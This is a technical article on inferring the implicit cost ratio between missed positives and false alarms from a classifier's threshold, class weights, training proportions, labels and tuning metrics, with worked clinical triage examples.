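# Recovering the Error-Cost Ratio That a Trained Classifier or Policy Encodes

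## How a decision threshold contains a cost ratio

A triage tool that sends a patient to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is 9% or higher acts as if a missed emergency were about ten times as bad as a needless visit. That ratio follows from the 9% threshold by simple arithmetic, even if it appears nowhere in the tool's code or documents. The same arithmetic applies to a model that predicts reoffending or a chatbot that refuses requests it rates as dangerous.

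A classifier sorts cases into groups, and a policy chooses an action in each situation. When either must decide whether to act without knowing the truth, it can err by acting on a case that did not need it or by failing to act on one that did. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, so every such system trades them at some rate. Doctors, statisticians and machine-learning researchers mostly start with the costs of the errors and calculate the right threshold. Recovering the rate from a finished system means doing this calculation in reverse.

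### Four outcomes, one number

A positive case is one that calls for action, here a patient with an emergency. A cost matrix assigns a cost, in money, deaths or any other unit, to each of the four combinations of decision and truth.

| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Send to hospital | True positive, C_TP | False positive, C_FP |
| Keep at home | False negative, C_FN | True negative, C_TN |

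Correct decisions can carry costs too. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, filled in the matrix for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their unit was the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 5 for an unneeded operation, 0 for a healthy woman left alone, and 15 for a cancer found and treated, since some patients do badly even then. Treatment can therefore save 80 of the 95, and the cost ratio r sets that 80 against the 5:

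r = (C_FN − C_TP) / (C_FP − C_TN) = (95 − 15) / (5 − 0) = 16

Leaving out the 15 would give 19. When correct decisions cost nothing, r is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive.

The costs affect decisions only through r. Multiplying all four costs by ten changes only the unit, and adding 20 to each changes only the baseline, so r stays at 16. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, concluded that a two-by-two cost matrix has only one degree of freedom that matters for decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, stated the result in a form that is easy to check. The expected cost of any decision rule under the full matrix equals a constant times its expected cost under a matrix defined by a single number, plus a second constant. With the ADNEX costs, the constants are 85 and 15π,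 where π is the share of women with cancer. Neither constant depends on the rule, so both matrices rank all rules in the same order.

The reduction works only if the error in each column of the cost matrix costs more than the correct decision, a condition Elkan calls reasonableness. If operating on a cancer did more harm than missing it, the best policy would be never to operate, and there would be no threshold to find.

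Elkan also shows that it is easy to make mistakes in a cost matrix. One published with a German dataset of loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. He calls it contradictory, because a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is. A consistent matrix puts both refusals at 0 and a repaid loan at −1. With default as the positive case and refusal as the action, r is 5 in both matrices, although the bank's totals differ. The ratio is wrong only if someone counts the lost profit twice, as 1 for the refusal and −1 for the repaid loan, which lowers r to 2.5.

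### From costs to a threshold and back

Suppose a patient has probability p of an emergency. Sending her to hospital has an expected cost of p·C_TP + (1 − p)·C_FP, and keeping her at home costs p·C_FN + (1 − p)·C_TN. For small p it is cheaper to keep her at home, for large p to send her. The risk threshold t is the probability at which the two costs are equal:

t·(C_FN − C_TP) = (1 − t)·(C_FP − C_TN)

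Dividing both sides by (C_FP − C_TN) leaves t·r = 1 − t, and so

t = 1/(1 + r) and r = (1 − t)/t

Counting patients gives the same ratio. Of 100 patients who each have a 9% risk, 9 have an emergency and 91 do not. Sending them all causes 91 needless visits, and keeping them all at home misses 9 emergencies. If those two results are equally bad, one missed emergency is as bad as about 10.1 needless visits (91/9).

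| Risk threshold t | Of 100 patients exactly at the threshold | Cost ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 emergencies, 50 needless visits | 1 |
| 0.2 | 20 emergencies, 80 needless visits | 4 |
| 0.09 | 9 emergencies, 91 needless visits | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 emergency, 99 needless visits | 99 |

Small errors in t change r most when t is small. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 49% raises r from 1 to 1.04, while lowering it from 2% to 1% raises r from 49 to 99.

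Published work often reports the same quantity on another scale. Laidlaw and Russell's parameter c is the false positive's share of the two costs, which equals t. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, use c for the false negative's share, which is 1 − t, and warn that the literature often calls this proportion a "cost ratio". The same triage tool therefore has a c of 0.09 in the first notation and 0.91 in the second. It is worth checking whether any "cost ratio" below 1 is actually a share before comparing it with another.

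### When a cutoff is a probability

The formula takes a true probability, but an auditor finds a score cutoff, τ, in the software, and the system acts when the model's output is above τ. Whether τ can replace t in the formula depends on the model and on the population it serves.

The base rate, π, is the share of positive cases in a stated population. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer that detects 40% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other men. If the base rate is 10%, testing 1,000 men yields 40 true positives and 90 false positives, so a man who tests positive has a 31% chance of having the cancer. If the base rate is 1%, the same test yields 4 true positives and 99 false positives, and the chance falls to 4%. The base rate affects p, the probability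 that a case is positive given its result, but does not appear in the threshold formula, t = 1/(1 + r). A model trained where emergencies are common will therefore overstate p where they are rare unless someone corrects it.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 9 in 100 of the patients it gives a 9% risk turn out to have an emergency. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The model's probabilities added up to only about 353, so it understated the risk. At a cost ratio of 9 the right risk threshold is 10%, but the cutoff with the lowest total cost in these data was 6%. Putting 6% into the formula would give a ratio of nearly 16 instead of 9.

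Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that, for a single decision, the model only needs to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. With a 9% cutoff, a predicted risk of 60% or 80% can be wrong and still lead to the right decision, as long as the patient's true risk is above 9%. Calibration also does not guarantee that a model is useful. A model that assigns every patient the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another.

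Discrimination measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, whatever the cutoff. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten does not change the AUROC, although a man at 40% risk would then hear that his risk was 4% and decline a biopsy. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for the best model for recognising emergencies early. That AUROC is compatible with a threshold of 9%, 50% or any other value, so it carries no information about the cost ratio.

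### Operating points and ROC curves

Setting a cutoff gives the system an operating point, the pair of its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate. At a 10% cutoff, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones in the data of Van Calster and colleagues, an operating point of 95% and 36%. The cost ratio r describes the trade-off between false positives and false negatives at the threshold, whereas the overall counts of these errors depend on how many easy and hard cases the population contains. Here the overall counts were 164 false positives and 20 false negatives, and their ratio of 8.2 is close to the 9 that a 10% threshold implies only by coincidence. In the data of Wynants and colleagues, the same model at the same cutoff made about 14 false positives for each false negative.

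The ROC curve (for receiver operating characteristic) shows that exchange. It plots every operating point that one scoring model can reach as its cutoff moves, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the true-positive rate up the side. Wynants and colleagues report several points on such a curve:

| Cutoff | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 39% |
| 10% | 97% | 30% |
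| 20% | 93% | 20% |
| 50% | 76% | 10% |

In the data, 41% of the women had cancer. Per 1,000 women, lowering the cutoff from 20% to 6% finds about 20 more cancers and adds about 112 false positives, or 5.5 for each extra cancer. This is between 4 and 16, the ratios that the two cutoffs imply.

In the limit of very small steps this exchange becomes the slope of the curve. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that all operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, whose slope in the present notation is

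slope = (1 − π) / (π·r)

The best operating point is where the highest such line touches the curve. In their example, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. If both errors cost the same, the line has a slope of 5 and touches the steep lower-left part of the curve, where the system rarely acts. If a false negative costs 25 times as much as a false positive, the slope is 1/5 and the line touches the flat upper part, where the system acts often.

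### Encoded and declared ratios

The encoded ratio is the cost ratio that would make a system's decision boundary the best one. It describes how the system behaves. The declared ratio is the one the people responsible say they intend, if they state one. A hospital might declare that a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless visit but use a tool whose threshold is 9%. The encoded ratio is then about 10, so either the threshold or the declaration needs correcting.

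A declared ratio may be a range. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries would accept thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery from 5% to 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1.5.

The cost ratio implied by a threshold need not match what anyone believes. The study *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* describes check-ups in Akita, Japan, where about 800 people attend and most municipalities have capacity for 300 to 350 follow-up assessments. One cutoff would refer about 310 people and find 137 cases, while a lower one would refer about 600 and find 203. The extra 290 referrals would find 66 more cases and lead to 224 needless assessments, or 3.4 for each additional case. Stopping at 310 therefore implies that missing a case is less bad than 3.4 needless assessments, but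 no one there need believe this, because the limit is set by staff time.

A system can encode a cost ratio even if no one weighed the errors, because any system that answers yes or no has to switch between them at some threshold. That threshold is often the software's default. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which, as Elkan notes, puts the implicit threshold at 0.5 and so the ratio at 1. He also proved how changing the share of negative training examples moves that threshold. In other cases, the threshold is chosen to meet a performance target. *Diagnostic triage for ultrasound-detected subclinical insulin injection–related lipohypertrophy in older adults* studied which diabetes patients to refer for a scan of tissue changes at their injection sites. It set a cutoff of 0.0845 to catch 90% of cases and another of 0.0684 to catch 95%. If the model is calibrated, these cutoffs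 encode ratios of 10.8 and 13.6, though the targets did not include costs.

Sometimes no single ratio exists. Provost and Fawcett prove that a classifier is optimal for some combination of costs and base rate if and only if it lies on the upper-left edge of the convex hull, the outline a string would take if stretched over all the available operating points. If a system lies below that edge, some alternative, or a mixture of two, has a lower expected cost at every ratio. A system at a corner of the edge is the best choice for a whole range of ratios, and yes-or-no tools without an adjustable cutoff are usually of this kind. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* compared tools that English ambulance services could use to identify major injuries. One tool, with a true-positive rate of 37% and a false-positive rate of 5%, was the best of those compared for anyone willing to accept between 6 and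 16 false positives per true positive, so it encodes that range relative to the other tools in the study.

### Matching the method to the evidence

Few auditors can see a system's risk threshold directly. Which calculation they can use depends on what they have.

| What the auditor can see | Method | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Settings: training proportions, class weights, cutoff | Convert the settings into a risk threshold, then take r = (1 − t)/t | Calibration, and the base rates in training and in use |
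| The metric used for tuning | Find the ratio at which the metric's favourite cutoff is also the cheapest | Often the base rate; for some metrics the best score reached |
| Error counts at one operating point | Find the range of ratios for which the system beats acting always and acting never | The base rate in use |
| A full ROC curve with the operating point marked | Read the slope at that point and solve for r | The base rate in use |
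| Individual decisions | Find the probability at which decisions switch, the approach known as inverse decision theory | A trustworthy probability for each case, including some near the switch |
| Rewards and penalties | Subtract the payoff of each error from that of the matching correct decision, and divide | Evidence that training achieved what the rewards favour |
| A series of checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training | Measure both error rates at each checkpoint and follow the operating point as the data change | The same test cases throughout, and a record of the training mixture |

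## Calculating the ratio from training proportions, class weights and cutoffs

A cutoff of 0.5 encodes a cost ratio of 1 only if the model's output is a true probability for the population it serves. When positive cases are rare, developers often add more of them to the training data or give errors on them more weight, and both steps raise the model's outputs. A case that scores 0.5 may then have a true risk of 1%. An auditor who knows the training proportions and class weights can usually correct for this shift with arithmetic.

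### A formula with three factors

The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that a case is positive divided by the chance that it is not. A base rate of 20% is odds of 0.25. In this form Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds for one case = odds in the population × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the case's features among positive cases divided by their frequency among negative ones. If a pattern of symptoms is ten times as common in emergencies as in other visits, and 1% of visits are emergencies, seeing the pattern raises the odds of an emergency from 1/99 to 10/99, a probability of about 9%.

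A model learns from its training data, so its output q reflects the odds in that data and not the odds where it works. Class weights act like extra copies of examples. A positive weight of 2 makes each positive example count twice in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A model that fits its weighted training data well therefore gives

q/(1 − q) = training odds × (positive weight / negative weight) × likelihood ratio

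At the decision boundary q equals the score cutoff τ, so

likelihood ratio at the boundary = [τ/(1 − τ)] / [training odds × (positive weight / negative weight)]

Multiplying this by the deployed odds gives the true odds of a case at the boundary, t/(1 − t). The cost ratio r is the inverse of those odds:

r = [(1 − τ)/τ] × [training odds / deployed odds] × [positive weight / negative weight]

The derivation assumes that only the mix of positive and negative cases differs between training and use. If the emergencies in the training data were more severe than those the tool is later used on, the likelihood ratios would differ too, and the formula's result would be wrong by an unknown amount.

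Elkan proved the forward version of this result in 2001. To turn a learner's built-in threshold p₀ into a target threshold p*, a developer should multiply the number of negative training examples by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

A hospital that wants a cost ratio of 10 needs a threshold of 1/11. If its software always uses a threshold of 0.5, the theorem says to multiply the number of negative training examples by 1/10, so the hospital should keep one in ten of them. The three-factor formula inverts the theorem to calculate the cost ratio, and allows for a deployed base rate that differs from the one in the original data.

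Ling and Sheng (2008) write in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that class proportions and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the positives has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. We therefore can't tell from the settings why a developer chose them. She may balance a training set because misses have a high cost, because she expects half of future cases to be positive, or out of habit, and the formula returns the same r each time.

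### Two examples, and what happens when the base rate drifts

Take a model whose training data is half positive, with equal weights and a cutoff of 0.5, in a population where 1% of cases are positive. The first and third factors are 1. The training odds are 1 and the deployed odds 1/99, so

r = 1 × 99 × 1 = 99

and the system acts on any case whose true risk is above 1%.

A second model has 20% positives in training, a positive weight of 2 and a cutoff of 0.8, and works where the base rate is 0.5%. A cutoff of 0.8 looks cautious about acting, and on a calibrated model it would encode a ratio of 0.25. The other two factors reverse that impression:

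r = (0.2/0.8) × (0.25 / 0.005025) × 2 = 0.25 × 49.75 × 2 ≈ 24.9

The true risk at this boundary is 3.9%.

Now suppose that nobody touches either system while the base rate changes.

| Deployed base rate | r in the first example | r in the second example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 399 | 49.9 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 24.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 12.4 |
| 2% | 49 | 6.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 2.4 |

The true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every row. But when positive cases become half as common, a borderline case is about half as likely to be positive, so acting on it makes sense only if a miss is about twice as bad. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best classifier depends only on the product of the cost ratio and the base-rate odds. In the second example, that product is 0.125 throughout. To keep r at 25 after the base rate rose to 2%,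 the operator would have to lower the cutoff from 0.8 to about 0.5.

Using one ratio for a whole system also means assuming one weight per class. Elkan argues that this makes little sense for card payments. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a genuine one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. The right ratio is 5.5 for a $100 payment and 25.5 for a $1,000 payment. If a developer weights training examples by amount, the auditor has to calculate r separately for each payment amount.

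### What the software defaults encode

Many developers never choose these settings. By default, the Python library scikit-learn labels a case positive when its estimated probability is above 0.5, or when its decision score is above 0 if the model gives scores instead. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* calls these hard-coded rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". The guide also shows a classifier tuned to an insurance company's own measure of profit and loss, with a cutoff near 0.02. If that model is calibrated, the company's cost ratio is about 49, compared with 1 under the default cutoff. The library's automatic tool for choosing a cutoff maximises balanced accuracy unless the user picks another metric, and balanced accuracy implies its own cost ratio.

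Class weights also default to 1. The alternative is an option named "balanced", for which scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic* gives the weight of a class as the number of examples divided by the number of classes times the size of that class. With 100 positives among 1,000 examples, the weights are 5 for positives and 0.56 for negatives, a ratio of 9. This is exactly the inverse of the training odds, so the two cancel in the formula, which reduces to

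r = [(1 − τ)/τ] × (1 / deployed odds)

At a cutoff of 0.5, "balanced" therefore sets the cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm, to the number of negative cases divided by the number of positive cases. The ratio is 999 for a condition that affects one person in 1,000 and 9 for one that affects one in ten, regardless of how serious the condition is. Ling and Sheng mention the same rule as a way to set costs when they are unknown.

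Other libraries offer the same choice under different names. The documentation for PyTorch, which is used mostly for neural networks, advises a positive weight of 3 for a dataset of 100 positives and 300 negatives, so that the loss acts as if there were 300 of each. LightGBM, which builds ensembles of decision trees, sets its positive weight to 1 and turns off its option for unbalanced data by default. Its documentation warns that changing either setting will produce poor estimates of the class probabilities. XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* recommends balancing the weights if only the ranking of cases matters, but says that if the probability itself must be right, "you cannot re-balance the dataset".

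| Settings, with a cutoff of 0.5 | r in general | r at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Original data, positive weight 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Original data, "balanced" weights | 1 / deployed odds | 99 |
| Data resampled to half positive, equal weights | 1 / deployed odds | 99 |
| Data resampled to half positive, plus weights calculated from the original counts | (1 / deployed odds)² | 9,801 |

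The first four rows assume a model that fits its weighted data well, and all five assume that the original data has the deployed base rate. The last row shows an easy mistake to make when one person prepares the data and another trains the model. If the software calculates "balanced" weights after the resampling, they are all 1 and the problem doesn't occur.

Classifiers with more than two classes usually choose the class with the highest probability (argmax). With two classes, this is the same as a cutoff of 0.5, but with more, the probability at which a class is chosen depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. A triage model that gives 40% to "stay at home", 35% to "see a doctor today" and 25% to "go to hospital" will choose "stay at home", even though it estimates a 60% chance that the patient needs care.

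Automated tools can make the training share hard to establish. *Imbalanced modeling in Driverless AI* describes software that tries special algorithms whenever it classifies a dataset as imbalanced. These algorithms train a model many times on different samples, with different balancing ratios, and combine the results. The auditor then has no single training share to put into the formula, and must also find out whether the tool converts its outputs back to the original base rate. If it does, the second and third factors drop out and only the cutoff matters.

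Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, argues that keeping the default weights is itself a judgement about which error is worse. He found little sign that anyone makes that judgement openly. One of his examples is a validation study of a youth risk assessment in Hennepin County, Minnesota, which does not mention false positives or false negatives.

### Checking the formula on clinical models

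In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) produced data that allow a test. They retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, once on the original data and three times on data balanced to half positive, each time by a different method. Random undersampling discards negatives, and random oversampling duplicates positives. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial positives between a real one and one of its nearest neighbours. The test data kept their original proportions.

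Balancing barely affected discrimination, with AUROC typically falling by 0.002 to 0.01. It made the probabilities worse, raising the Brier score, their mean squared error, by 0.029 to 0.080.

Andersen and colleagues also report a calibration intercept for each model. When the intercept and slope are fitted together, the intercept is the true log-odds of a case that the model scores at 50%. At a cutoff of 0.5, the encoded ratio is therefore e^(−intercept), which can be compared with the formula's result.

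| Model and outcome (base rate) | r from the formula | r after undersampling | r after oversampling | r after SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coronary artery disease (11.1%) | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Neural network, self-reported diabetes (13.9%) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Gradient boosting, death from sepsis (7.4%) | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| XGBoost, undiagnosed diabetes (4.0%) | 24 | 31 | 26 | 6.1 |
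| Gradient boosting, death within 48 hours in intensive care (4.6%) | 20.7 | 23.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

(The sepsis model predicted survival, so its intercepts have the opposite sign.)

The formula is almost exact for logistic regression. In the last row, it works after undersampling but overstates r eightfold after oversampling and about fifteenfold after SMOTE, probably because of memorisation. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, and with enough features it can fit each duplicated patient without raising the scores of similar new patients. The sepsis model could not do this because it used only age, sex and the number of previous episodes, which many patients share.

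Results from one dataset differ from the formula for another reason. Andersen and colleagues give 9.6% as the share of positive weeks in their data on low blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, which implies a ratio of 9.4 after balancing. The XGBoost intercepts imply a ratio of about 2.7 after either oversampling or undersampling. The model trained on the original data has a Brier score of 0.138, while a constant forecast of 9.6% would score 0.087 if the base rate were 9.6%. A well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.83 should not do worse than a constant forecast, so the test data probably contained far more than 9.6% positives. An auditor who takes the base rate from a paper's description of its data can therefore calculate the wrong ratio.

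### Learners that barely respond to rebalancing

Elkan proved the theorem but doubted that it was a good way to build classifiers. He argued that changing the training proportions has little effect on two of the standard methods of the time.

The first was the decision tree, which splits cases into ever smaller groups, or leaves. Elkan showed that class proportions do not affect one common criterion for choosing splits and affect others only slightly. Weights can still change the label of a leaf that contains both classes, but if the tree grows until each leaf holds a single class, a leaf with only negatives stays negative at any weight. Pruning, which merges leaves afterwards, is very sensitive to proportions. When positives are rare, it can reduce the whole tree to a single leaf that labels every case negative.

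His other case was naive Bayes, a method that treats features as independent within each class. Rebalancing changes only its estimate of the base rate, but its real weakness is that it counts overlapping evidence twice, which makes its probabilities too extreme. If a dataset contains the same feature in two columns, naive Bayes squares that feature's likelihood ratio. With a base rate of 1% in training and use, equal weights and a cutoff of 0.5, the formula gives r = 1. The model reaches its cutoff when the squared likelihood ratio is 99, so the true likelihood ratio is √99, or about 9.95. The true odds at the cutoff are therefore 9.95/99, and the encoded ratio is the inverse of those odds, about 9.95.

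Elkan advised training on the data as they are and applying the cost threshold to the resulting probabilities. This also makes an audit easier, because the error-cost ratio can then be calculated from the cutoff alone.

Modern tree ensembles show the same resistance. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained random forests and gradient boosting models on five public datasets with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive, using five-fold cross-validation repeated with ten random seeds. The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

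| Treatment | Mean calibration error, five datasets | Calibration error at 70 negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.008 |
| "Balanced" class weights | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.395 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.006 |

Liu recommends class weights to anyone who needs calibrated probabilities, because they disturb calibration so little. That small effect also makes the weights an unreliable guide to the cost ratio. If they had worked as the formula assumes, they would have raised the outputs about as much as undersampling did. On the most imbalanced dataset the outputs hardly moved, so a cutoff of 0.5 probably encodes a ratio much nearer to 1 than to the 70 that the settings imply. The warnings in the XGBoost and LightGBM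 documentation describe the opposite outcome, and the clinical results include both. How far a weight shifts a tree ensemble's outputs depends on how closely the ensemble fits its training data, so an auditor can find out only by testing the ensemble.

Changing the class weights and moving the cutoff can also have different effects when a model is too simple. Dmochowski and colleagues proved that, given enough data, moving a fitted model's cutoff is the best response to any cost ratio if the model can represent the true probabilities. Otherwise, the best boundary changes direction as well as position. In their example, a linear classifier separates two overlapping clouds of points whose ideal boundary is curved. The best lines at the two extremes of the cost ratio are at right angles to each other. Cases along such a line have different true risks, so the formula's single r is at best an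 average for that boundary.

### Synthetic cases, small samples and recalibration

The usual correction for a changed base rate, the same odds multiplication as in the formula, assumes that the features of positive cases stay the same when their number changes. This holds for duplication but not for SMOTE, which creates artificial positives between real ones, where there may be no real patients. Liu tested whether the correction could improve the calibration of gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE. The calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset of adult incomes it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu suggests that the change in the positives' features is the reason but did not test this directly. Memorisation could produce the same result, because if it kept SMOTE from shifting the model's probabilities, correcting for a shift would make good probabilities worse.

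Undersampling should suit the formula better because it only removes cases at random, and the clinical intercepts support this. However, it discards a lot of data. Liu's most imbalanced dataset had 34 positives, which left about 50 training cases per run after undersampling. Liu attributes the calibration error of 0.395 mainly to the small sample, because a balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But that comparison sample was also half positive, so it cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balance. A model that learned almost nothing from half-positive data would score everyone near 50% when only 1.4% are positive, giving an error close to 0.49. The changed proportions could therefore account for most of the damage. With so few positives, drawing the sample again would also shift the boundary, and therefore r.

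Recalibration repairs much of this. The developer holds back some data with the original proportions and fits a curve from the model's scores to the observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. In Liu's experiments, either method brought the SMOTE models' calibration error below that of untreated models, and Platt scaling left their AUROC within 0.002 of the untreated models'. But Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always undo the harm. Liu's evidence also comes from only two kinds of model on five datasets, so an auditor should check the recalibrated probabilities.

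Recalibration also changes the encoded ratio if the cutoff stays the same. In the first worked example, r = 99. Perfect recalibration cancels the effect of balancing, so a cutoff of 0.5 then corresponds to a true risk of 50%, and r falls to 1. To keep the old decisions, the developer would have to lower the cutoff to 1%. An auditor therefore needs to know whether anyone recalibrated the model and, if so, whether they chose the cutoff before or after.

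Published papers seldom help with this calculation. Intharah and colleagues examined the full texts of 110 studies that applied resampling to a practical problem, and found that only two assessed calibration. Forty-six reported results from test data that had itself been resampled, so their base rates and precision don't describe the population where the model would be used.

### Outputs that only look like probabilities

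Some training losses produce scores between 0 and 1 that are not probabilities, even on the original data. A common example is focal loss, which is popular for detecting rare objects in images. It multiplies the usual loss for each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is here the score of the correct class, so examples the model already gets right count for little. This pulls scores towards the middle.

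The distortion follows from the loss itself. For a positive-class score q and γ = 2, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the true odds of a case with that score:

true odds = [q²/(1 − q) − 2q·ln(1 − q)] / [(1 − q)²/q − 2(1 − q)·ln q]

At q = 0.5 the two halves are equal and the odds are 1, so the default cutoff still encodes a ratio of 1. At q = 0.2 the odds are 0.024, so a cutoff of 0.2 encodes r ≈ 41, compared with r = 4 on a calibrated model. With focal loss, the first factor in the formula therefore has to be the inverse of these true odds, not (1 − τ)/τ.

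Support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, pose a similar problem. With equal weights, a score of zero corresponds roughly to a 50% risk, but a score of 1.3 doesn't correspond to any fixed probability. If an operator has moved the cutoff away from zero, the auditor needs labelled cases to estimate the risk at the new cutoff.

### Thresholds inherited from labels

The calculations so far assume that each label records the truth about a case, but labels often record a person's decision. A moderator who marks a comment as abusive has already weighed the risk of leaving it up against the risk of removing it, and a model trained on her labels predicts what she would decide. If she removes comments that she thinks have at least a 20% chance of causing harm, a model that copies her perfectly will do the same at a cutoff of 0.5. Calculating the ratio from the model's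 settings would then give r = 1, even though its behaviour encodes r = 4.

MetaCost, described by Ling and Sheng and by Dmochowski and colleagues, uses this effect deliberately. It estimates each training example's probability of being positive, relabels the example according to the cost threshold, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the new labels. With a cost ratio of 10, every example with a probability above 9% is labeled positive. The final training run uses equal weights and a cutoff of 0.5, so the ratio of 10 can't be recovered from those settings alone.

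Such hidden thresholds do not multiply with the other factors. If annotators switch sharply from "no" to "yes" at a 20% risk, an accurate model's output jumps from near 0 to near 1 at the same point. Doubling the positive weight or lowering the cutoff to 0.3 then hardly moves the boundary, although the formula would give a large change in the ratio.

When several people label each item, the rule for combining their votes also adds a threshold. Assuming annotators vote independently, the second column below gives the share of annotators who would have to flag an item for a model trained on the combined label to output 0.5. The last column is calculated by treating that share as the probability that the item is harmful.

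| Rule for a positive label | Share of annotators who would flag an item at the boundary | r |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five annotators flags it | 13% | 6.7 |
| Any of three flags it | 21% | 3.8 |
| At least two of three flag it | 50% | 1 |
| All three flag it | 79% | 0.26 |

Switching from "any of three" to a majority vote thus cuts the ratio to about a quarter, without changing the model, the weights or the cutoff. The same applies to the verdicts used to train chatbots to refuse requests. An auditor with the individual votes can recalculate the labels under each rule and count how many change.

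The question put to labelers also affects the ratio. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether an item had certain factual features, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, and asked others whether the item broke a rule about those features. The factual answers implied more violations than the direct judgments did, and models trained on the factual labels were harsher. A developer who uses factual labels to enforce a rule therefore raises the encoded ratio without deciding to.

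Even laboratory results involve this kind of choice. In the data of Andersen and colleagues, undiagnosed diabetes means a long-term blood sugar reading (HbA1c) of at least 48 mmol/mol, and elevated ketones means at least 0.6 mmol/L. These cutoffs apply to measurements, not probabilities, so they do not enter the formula, but they do determine what counts as a false negative. Lowering the ketone cutoff would add milder cases to the positives, and a ratio of 10 would then describe a less serious kind of false negative.

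## The cost ratios built into common metrics and tuning targets

Developers often choose the cutoff that maximizes some metric on held-out data, as scikit-learn's automatic tool does with balanced accuracy. The choice of metric sets a cost ratio between missed positives and false positives, even if the developers never discuss costs, because finding one more positive case raises the metric by some amount and adding a false positive lowers it by another.

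Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, proved that acting when the true probability exceeds some threshold is optimal for any metric that depends only on the counts of the four outcomes and never falls when an error is corrected. The classifier may have to choose at random for cases exactly at the threshold. Each such metric's best cutoff therefore corresponds to a risk threshold t and a cost ratio r.

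Suppose that turning a false negative into a true positive raises the metric by a, and turning a false positive into a true negative raises it by b. For a case exactly at the best cutoff, acting and holding back are equally good, so t·a = (1 − t)·b. Since (1 − t)/t = r,

r = a/b

with a and b measured at the best cutoff.

### Accuracy, Youden's index and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions. Correcting one error of either kind among n cases raises it by 1/n, so r = 1 at every base rate. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the standard warning that a rule that never acts has an accuracy of 0.990 when 1% of cases are positive. That rule is hard to improve on if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. It looks absurd because few people would accept that ratio for a rare disease.

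Youden's index is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With P positive and N negative cases, correcting a false negative adds 1/P to the index and correcting a false positive adds 1/N. Hence

r = N/P = (1 − π)/π

which is 99 at a base rate of 1%, as with "balanced" class weights and a cutoff of 0.5. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, equals half of Youden's index plus a half, so it has the same best cutoff and the same ratio. On a calibrated model that cutoff is the base rate itself. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* gives the implied ratio as one minus the prevalence, which is the false negative's share of the two costs (0.99 at a 1% base rate).

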